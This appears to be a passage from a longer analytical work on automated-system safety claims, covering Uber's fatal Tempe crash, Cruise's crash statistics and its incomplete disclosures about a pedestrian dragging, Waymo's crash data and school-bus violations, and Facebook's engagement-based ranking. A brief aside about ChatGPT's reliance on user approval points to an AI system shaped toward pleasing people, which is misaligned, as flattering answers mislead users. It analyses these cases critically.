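Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but whenever the software relabeled her, it discarded the evidence of her crossing and went back to predicting that she would stay put or travel alongside the car. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that this would no longer work and detected an emergency for the first time.

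Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers routinely. However, the software was not equipped to predict jaywalking.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or a very abrupt change in braking. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second without warning the operator that the delay had begun. The delay was meant to give the software time to check whether the danger was real and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber had added it because the software raised false alarms, which could have made the car brake violently for no reason.

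If the danger remained after the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even if braking harder would make the crash less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB accepted that holding off on braking might make technical sense in a system still under development, but it objected that little remained to protect a pedestrian if the software was wrong.

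The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists and could have provided some protection, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These were real problems, but the companies solved both within nine months of the crash.

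Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had a stake in this result, and it assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham, a British research center, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

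Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two operators in each car, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. It then removed the second operator and had the driver record events too, using a tablet meant to make the job easier. Uber told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including Cruise, were using two people.

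The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The operator last looked down about six seconds before impact, for five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

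The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision. It also cited decades of research showing that people are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. On this evidence, making a system more reliable makes the person watching it less likely to catch its next mistake. Uber had cameras facing its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and fired nine. But it usually looked at the videos only after someone had reported a problem. Nobody had reported this operator, and the NTSB found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed the operator's recordings.

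### Robbie Miller's email

Uber's executives had received a more direct warning on March 13, five days before the crash. Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its head of software. Gizmodo Australia identified the recipients after the news site The Information published the email that December.

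Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" (Fortune, 2018) and that the unit needed a culture rooted in safety. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) also reports Miller's complaint that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller said that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles and that backup drivers had to take control every one to three miles. Miller also said that Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove on a sidewalk. Miller called the drivers poorly trained and, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), proposed putting a second person back in every car.

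Some of these figures are less damning than they first appear. Cruise later estimated that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had a collision, counting minor ones, at least once every 20,000 miles. Miller's count of damaged cars is also hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have counted damage from when people were driving, or scrapes that Uber did not log as crashes.

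The part about operators is much stronger. Miller identified the safeguard that was about to fail and proposed the remedy that Uber adopted when it resumed testing in December 2018. Miller wrote the email before the crash, so hindsight can't have shaped it. The recipients had only five days to respond and may have received other complaints that came to nothing. Still, putting a second person in the car required no new technology, and Uber had been doing it six months earlier.

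Nobody at Uber had the specific job of assessing such a warning. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management.

Uber's record on its Tempe route was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 logged incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of three, 50,000 runs without such a crash are still consistent with a rate as high as one in about 17,000 runs. Many of those runs also had two people in the car, so they provide little evidence of how the software would perform with one person who wasn't watching.

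### Cruise's first million miles

Cruise had a much better case than Uber that its cars were safe. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021, and by February 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with nobody behind the wheel. That spring, Cruise reported in a post titled *Cruise's Safety Record Over 1 Million Driverless Miles* that, compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 54% fewer collisions, 92% fewer collisions in which they were the main contributor, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. That summer it bought full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers".

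Cruise sensibly compared its cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It worked with transportation researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, who studied 5.6 million miles of such driving. National statistics gave one reported collision for every 515,000 miles, but they leave out many minor crashes and include a lot of easy rural driving.

Cruise's cars had 36 collisions in their million miles. Their sensors could detect the tap of a hand, so the company had to work out which of these contacts a human driver would have reported. Its figure of 54% fewer collisions than human drivers depends on how it did this. If human drivers had one collision every 20,000 miles, they would have 50 in a million miles, and Cruise's 36 would be only 28% fewer. The 54% could still be right, because Cruise estimated a somewhat higher human collision rate and did not treat every light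 touch as comparable. But readers have to trust how it matched the two sets of data.

Later in 2023, Cruise compared the same million miles with the researchers' finished benchmark and announced larger reductions of 65% in all crashes, 94% in crashes where its car was mainly to blame, and 74% in crashes with a meaningful risk of injury. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, promoted the results on X as highly significant. IoT World Today pointed out that the benchmark gave only an overall crash rate. Cruise had produced the comparisons on blame and injury risk in its own additional analysis.

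Even if every percentage was right, the record could show very little about severe injuries. Only one of the 36 collisions led to a reported injury, so the 95% range for the true rate runs from about one injury in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. There were no deaths, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of three deaths per million miles, about 275 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

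Cruise tried to get around this by counting collisions that carried a "meaningful risk of injury." This is reasonable, but it works only if severe injuries come from the same kinds of events. Five of Cruise's 36 collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles, and in all five the person had touched a stationary Cruise car. The million miles therefore included no case of a moving Cruise car hitting a pedestrian, and so gave no information about what the car would do after hitting one.

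Cruise acknowledged in its post that the record was only beginning to gain statistical power. But it also cited a RAND projection that cars 10% safer than human drivers could prevent 600,000 American deaths over 35 years, and said that it appeared to be on track to "far exceed" that benefit. Its evidence was a million miles of driving in which most of the collisions were minor.

Uber's assurance was weak because the company offered nothing to check it against. Cruise's was harder to fault because the company used numbers to answer a real question, and readers could easily miss when it began addressing a different question.

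### Children and holes in the road

Staff at Cruise also worried about dangers that its collision figures did not cover. In internal safety documents, which the news site The Intercept reported on in November 2023, they warned that the cars might not take extra care around children, who are more likely than adults to run suddenly into the street. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its side mirror at 28 miles per hour.

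According to the documents, the cars also had trouble detecting holes, including construction pits. Cruise estimated that, with its fleet at the time, one of its cars would drive into an empty pit about once a year and into a pit with people in it about once every four years.

Cruise replied that children were its highest safety priority and that its cars had never hit one on the road. It put the risk of a collision with a child at one in 300 million miles and said it had since lowered that risk. The estimate came from simulation and may have been fair, but Cruise would have needed to drive hundreds of millions of miles on real roads to confirm it.

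Cruise deserves credit for looking for such hazards and quantifying them. Any serious safety program produces documents that look alarming when they leak, and these leaked just after a scandal. Neither hazard contributed to the October crash. The documents are better evidence about Cruise's public claims. While the company publicly claimed that its cars outperformed human drivers by a wide margin, its own staff had listed situations in which most human drivers would do better.

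### The crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a pedestrian entered a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco against a red light and paused in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car steered slightly to the right and braked hard but still hit her. The Nissan's driver fled.

After a collision, the car's software was programmed either to keep the car where it was or to pull it over out of traffic. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, which triggered the command to pull over. The car moved forward about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath, then stopped. She survived with critical injuries.

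Most of what the public knows about the next few weeks comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators.

Early news stories blamed Cruise's car and did not mention the Nissan. A short video from the car showed that the Nissan had struck first, and Cruise's leaders set out to correct the story. Then, at 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in the company's emergency chat that the car had moved again after the impact, perhaps by one or two car lengths. Staff discussed the dragging on a 6 a.m. call that more than 100 people joined, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

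Around midday, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until they could better detect a person underneath or very close by. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it, citing the cars' overall driving and safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

This was the most consequential use of Cruise's statistics. The engineers had found a specific fault, and the executives responded by citing an average. That average could not show how the cars would behave in the next similar crash, because every car's software still had the fault.

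Vogt was probably right that such crashes were rare. When Cruise recalled the software of all 950 vehicles in November, it estimated that without an update a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, Fortune (2023) reported. At that rate, the chance of seeing one in the first million miles was between 1% and 10%, so a clean early record was likely even if the fault existed. The crash came after about five million miles. Vogt had also spoken of expanding Cruise far beyond its existing fleet, and a much larger fleet would have met the same "edge case" regularly.

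### What Cruise told reporters and regulators

Cruise planned to play the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, for regulators on October 3 and then answer their questions. Staff said repeatedly that the video would speak for itself. To work out what each audience saw and heard, Quinn Emanuel compared employees' recollections with messages and notes from the time.

| Audience on October 3 | Video | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
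|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second clip that left out the dragging | No |
| San Francisco mayor's office, 9:05 a.m. | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 10:30 a.m. | Interrupted; Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. | No |
| California DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | No |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m., by telephone | None; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered it | No |
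| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, played several times | Yes, when officials asked |

Cruise gave reporters the least accurate account. After the morning meetings, its press staff kept telling them that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, although senior members of the communications team knew by then that this was false. CNBC, ABC News and others published versions of the claim. Cruise did not drop it until October 13, a week after Forbes had reported the dragging based on a local politician's account.

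The meeting with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, is more revealing because Cruise had prepared to discuss the car's second movement. In a planning session, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called it the "biggest issue candidly" and said the company would need to explain it. At the meeting, Wood played the video over a poor home internet connection. On one attempt he paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed. Nobody from NHTSA or Cruise brought up the second movement.

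Cruise's written reports were incomplete too. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A Cruise paralegal who did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian forward drafted the first report without mentioning it. Neither of the two lawyers on the message thread added it. In the ten-day report, Cruise wrote that there was nothing to update. It included the dragging only in the third report, filed on November 3 after GM had pressed the matter.

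The DMV's officials say they never saw the end of the video on October 3. Most of the Cruise employees who attended the meeting believe they played the whole video, but one disagreed, and a forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Two people told Quinn Emanuel that a participant had afterward expressed relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. At a meeting with city officials that afternoon, the video ran without interruption. The officials saw the car move and asked about it, and two Cruise employees who were watching the video for the first time were startled.

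### Findings, penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because the car's behavior had raised doubts about the fleet's safety and because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. That same day, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that Cruise's cars "are involved in far fewer collisions than human drivers", as Fortune (2023) reported. Her statement may well have been true, but it addressed neither of the DMV's reasons. Cruise grounded its fleet within days, and Fortune (2023) reported Vogt's resignation in November.

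Quinn Emanuel published its findings in January 2024. It blamed poor leadership, mistaken judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead them. The second finding is more credible because the firm bluntly criticized its own client, but the firm had not interviewed any regulators. It also did not examine whether the cars were safe, which was outside its assignment. Smart Cities Dive reported that Cruise disclosed investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission the day the findings were published.

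The penalties came over the following year. Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle, and the commission eventually approved $112,500. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more charitable reading, at least for the written reports.

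All three penalties were for what Cruise had said or left out, not for how its car had driven. They totaled about $2.1 million, less than half a day's spending at Cruise's rate in the first nine months of 2023, when it spent $1.4 billion. Losing its permits and its regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion.

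## Waymo's crash statistics and its school bus failures

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, claims, much as Cruise did, that its cars crash less than human drivers. It bases this on far more driving than Cruise had, and it publishes its mileage, crash counts and method so that outsiders can check the calculation. Outside studies broadly support the claim. But in the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and some kept doing so after the company said it had fixed the problem.

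### 271 million miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death. It counts every crash regardless of who was at fault.

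| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

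Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement in the table, probably because a careful car can still do little about the driver behind it.

Waymo gives 95% confidence intervals with its rates. The overall injury figure is based on about 180 crashes, and its interval runs from roughly a 79% to an 85% reduction, if the human benchmark is right. The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can greatly affect such a small count, so the interval is wider, from 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo excludes possible serious-injury crashes for which it has not yet obtained a police report.

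Waymo does not report deaths separately on this page. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's test requires.

The company's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. These results have since had a test that few builders' claims in this field have had. Waymo has driven almost four times that distance again, with new software and in new places, and the reductions have stayed about the same or grown.

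### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then has to make the police records comparable with its own, which include even minor scrapes.

Many people never report their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a federal estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be around 75%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything understates its advantage on those measures.

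It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo's records track individual cars, so the rate of crashed vehicles is the fair comparison.

Finally, Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%, against 71% in Phoenix) because the benchmark is higher there. Any error in the benchmark would therefore make the calculated reduction wrong too.

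Critics object most to Waymo's use of the average human driver as its benchmark. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it far too low a bar. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. This is a good answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is less helpful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver. Cruise's benchmark of human ride-hail drivers came closer to that comparison.

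Other objections concern where and when the cars drive. Quartz (2026) noted that they travel only on city roads mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its data include little or no driving in snow and that it can't yet adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of this would easily explain an 82% reduction, but it limits where the figure applies.

Waymo is less careful in its publicity than in its method. In a September 2026 post, it called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between a count and an estimate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, which Waymo concedes has no simple confidence interval, it would be under 600.

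### What outside analyses found

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of the 736 crashes that self-driving companies had reported from 2021 to 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes judged worth reporting to the police over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive reported that this was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places, 4.06 per million miles.

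For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, though for an earlier period. It also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggested that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable might explain the San Francisco result. That is plausible, but Waymo's own calculation gives one of its largest reductions in injuries there, so the disagreement deserves more study.

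Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers, as summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This partly answers the complaint that the human benchmark is too low, although the drivers of newer cars can still include drunk drivers.

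All these rates depend on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. Its results also suggest that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up an unusually small share of driverless cars' crashes. The method can't show how often the cars crash, but misstated mileage would not explain this mix.

### Why the cars drove past school buses

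Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to stay stopped while the signals are on. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early. The company explained why in a recall notice it filed on December 10, 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, it released a version that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus. Cars that made this error drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

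Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and said no collisions had resulted. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The company had finished updating them by November 17, so the recall itself led to no further changes to the vehicles.

The August release probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo did not deploy it widely until mid-September, but the Austin Independent School District's count starts in the first week of classes in August. Schools in Atlanta told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations since May.

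### Who noticed first

The earliest record of the fault comes from Waymo's monitoring, which picked up a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus on September 22 and then went ahead too soon. Waymo only later identified this as the first known case. On the same day, a Waymo drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* that the local television station WXIA aired a video of a violation that month. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of media reports.

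Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company has not given the exact date, so it is unclear whether they were ahead of NHTSA. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*, the Atlanta incident prompted Austin's school district to review past footage from its school buses.

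On this evidence, Waymo probably found the pattern in its own data at about the same time as outsiders found it on video. The district deserves clearer credit for noticing that the fix hadn't worked.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo considered the fault urgent enough to fix outside its normal release schedule. An internal safety committee approved the fix on October 30, and the company began installing it on November 5. That day it wrote to the Austin district to reassure it about the updates.

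On November 20 the district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., Community Impact (2025) reported. The district's lawyer cited 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's reassurance, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one case, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Some of the five cars may not have had the update yet, but the district counted at least three more violations after November 17, when every car had it, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

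In early December, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall notice mentions that Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but it gives no rate for people or for Waymo. Waymo also tested its software with the district's buses in December. By mid-January, the district's count of illegal passes had reached 24 (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

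The best-documented later case happened in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, within the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

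Waymo had recalled its cars for a different failure. This time the software stopped the car, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, so Waymo may well have been right that its cars did better than people. A parent in Austin could still reasonably object that Waymo had promised to fix its cars, and that doing better than drivers who break the law doesn't meet that promise.

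In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of these incidents is not public.

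That finding shows that the fix didn't end the problem, but not that it was useless. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, and NHTSA had far longer to collect incidents afterward. Without knowing how many school buses the cars met in each period, outsiders can't tell whether the incident rate fell.

Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because violations can go uncited, as did the one Waymo itself recorded on September 22. As of early December, neither NHTSA's query nor the NTSB's investigation had concluded.

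### What an average over crashes leaves out

None of the school bus violations in the recall notice led to a collision, so none of them appears in Waymo's injury figures. Even if a car had hit and injured a child getting off a bus, Waymo's count of injury crashes with pedestrians would only have risen from seven to eight, and the reduction in such crashes would have fallen from 93% to about 91%.

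Something close to this happened on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened a separate investigation. The crash is presumably one of the seven.

A crash average is therefore a poor way to find a fault that appears only in one uncommon situation and usually does no harm. Such a fault can still be serious. The school bus rule, for example, exists for the rare occasion when a child steps out. Every car in the fleet may also share the fault, as at Cruise. In June 2026 Waymo had to recall nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites, another uncommon situation (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

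Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries when it announced the school bus recall. Cruise's executives had also cited an average in response to a specific fault, but they used it to justify keeping unrepaired cars on the road, while Waymo had already sent out a fix.

Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, as arguing from the IIHS study that people should judge these cars on data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video". That is sound advice for judging whether Waymo's cars are safer overall. But a video from Atlanta prompted both the federal investigation and Austin's search of its own footage, and the fault turned out to be in more than 3,000 cars.

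Waymo's claim that it has fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the streets where it operates has held up well. The size of the difference is less certain, and any effect on deaths remains unproven. Waymo's reassurance to the Austin schools did not hold up. Its claim to be better than people around school buses has not been tested publicly, but Waymo could allow such a test by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars meet and how many they pass.

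## Facebook and Instagram's recommendation systems

Researchers at Facebook, which owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta in October 2021, spent years studying how the company's recommendation systems affected people. They surveyed well over 100,000 users, interviewed teenagers and ran experiments on the feed. Some of their findings contradicted what executives were telling the public.

These internal signals were much more systematic than a complaint on Microsoft's support forum or one manager's email at Uber. Facebook had paid for the studies, and staff presented some of the results to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

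The public knows about this research mainly because of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied internal documents and disclosed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. The Wall Street Journal published the first articles about them in September 2021. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that 17 news organizations later obtained redacted copies. Haugen was a critic of the company, and reporters picked out the most striking pages, so the published documents probably make Facebook's research look more uniformly alarming than it was.

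### What Zuckerberg promised in 2018

On January 11, 2018, Zuckerberg announced a major change to the News Feed, Facebook's main page of posts. It would now favor "meaningful social interactions" (MSI to staff), especially among friends and family. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends* quotes his argument that contact with people we care about makes us "feel more connected and less lonely", while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be as good for us.

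Zuckerberg also predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook and that their time there would be more valuable. Fortune (2018) reported at the end of January that time on the site had fallen by roughly 5%, though this was only 20 days after the announcement. Internal tests in August 2018 also showed time falling, but an internal review in November 2019 listed more time spent looking at the News Feed among the change's benefits.

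Facebook said much less about its other motive, which was to get people commenting again. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice of engagement. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from the documents that likes, comments and reshares had all declined during 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site.

The company built the first version in just over a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of interaction they found meaningful, and ran three trials on a subset of users before launch. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that this research seemed quite limited because the document describing it did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

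The trials also missed how publishers and politicians would respond to the new feed, and including more users would not have fixed this. Both groups had little reason to change what they posted while only a small share of their audience had the feed, but they changed it once everyone did.

### How an angry post can outrank a calm one

Facebook calculates a separate score for each post that a user might see, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Its software predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways and gives each reaction a weight. In simplified form:

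score = *m* × (*p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + …)

Here each *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction, each *w* is the number of points for that reaction, and *m* depends on how close the people interacting are. The real system is far more complicated. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that it could use more than 10,000 signals to make its predictions.

In the first half of 2018, a like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth five, and so was resharing a post without adding text. A "significant" comment, generally one of about five words or more, was worth 30. Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people interacting had no connection beyond belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

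Suppose the software predicts these reactions for every 1,000 people who see two posts:

| Reaction | Points each | Photo of a garden | Attack on a local school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 likes, 100 points | 20 likes, 20 points |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 5 hearts, 25 points | 25 angry faces, 125 points |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 comments, 60 points | 15 comments, 450 points |
| **Total** | | **185 points** | **595 points** |

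The garden photo gets 107 reactions and the attack gets 60, but the attack scores more than three times as high. Most of its points come from comments, and insulting comments count as much as kind ones.

The closeness multiplier offered some protection. If friends are discussing the garden at full value and strangers are arguing about the school, the attack's score falls to 179 and the photo ranks slightly higher. If the people arguing belong to the same group, the attack scores 298 and still ranks first. Without any points for angry faces, the attack would score 470 at full value, so the comments matter more in this example than the emoji that later drew most of the publicity.

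A system like this measures what people respond to, which isn't always what they are glad to have seen. OpenAI later had a similar problem when it relied on users' approval of ChatGPT's answers.

### What Facebook's researchers found about outrage

Facebook already had evidence that its recommendations could lead people to extreme material. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that a company researcher, Monica Lee, had found in 2016 that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. The figure doesn't show how many people joined, and some of them might have found the groups anyway. But it meant Facebook was recommending groups it considered extremist.

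In the summer of 2018, Facebook repeatedly surveyed users, and many said the quality of their feeds had declined. The surveys were the first bad news about that year's change and the most direct check on Zuckerberg's forecast that time on the site would be more valuable. Users did find posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the effects of boosting comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

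In the fall Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that the formula was rewarding divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, so he had an interest in getting the formula changed.

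Facebook's staff checked the complaint against their own data. In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would take the path that "maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

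In April 2019 two other researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new formula. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the click data. Facebook's data scientists also found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, health misinformation and toxic posts.

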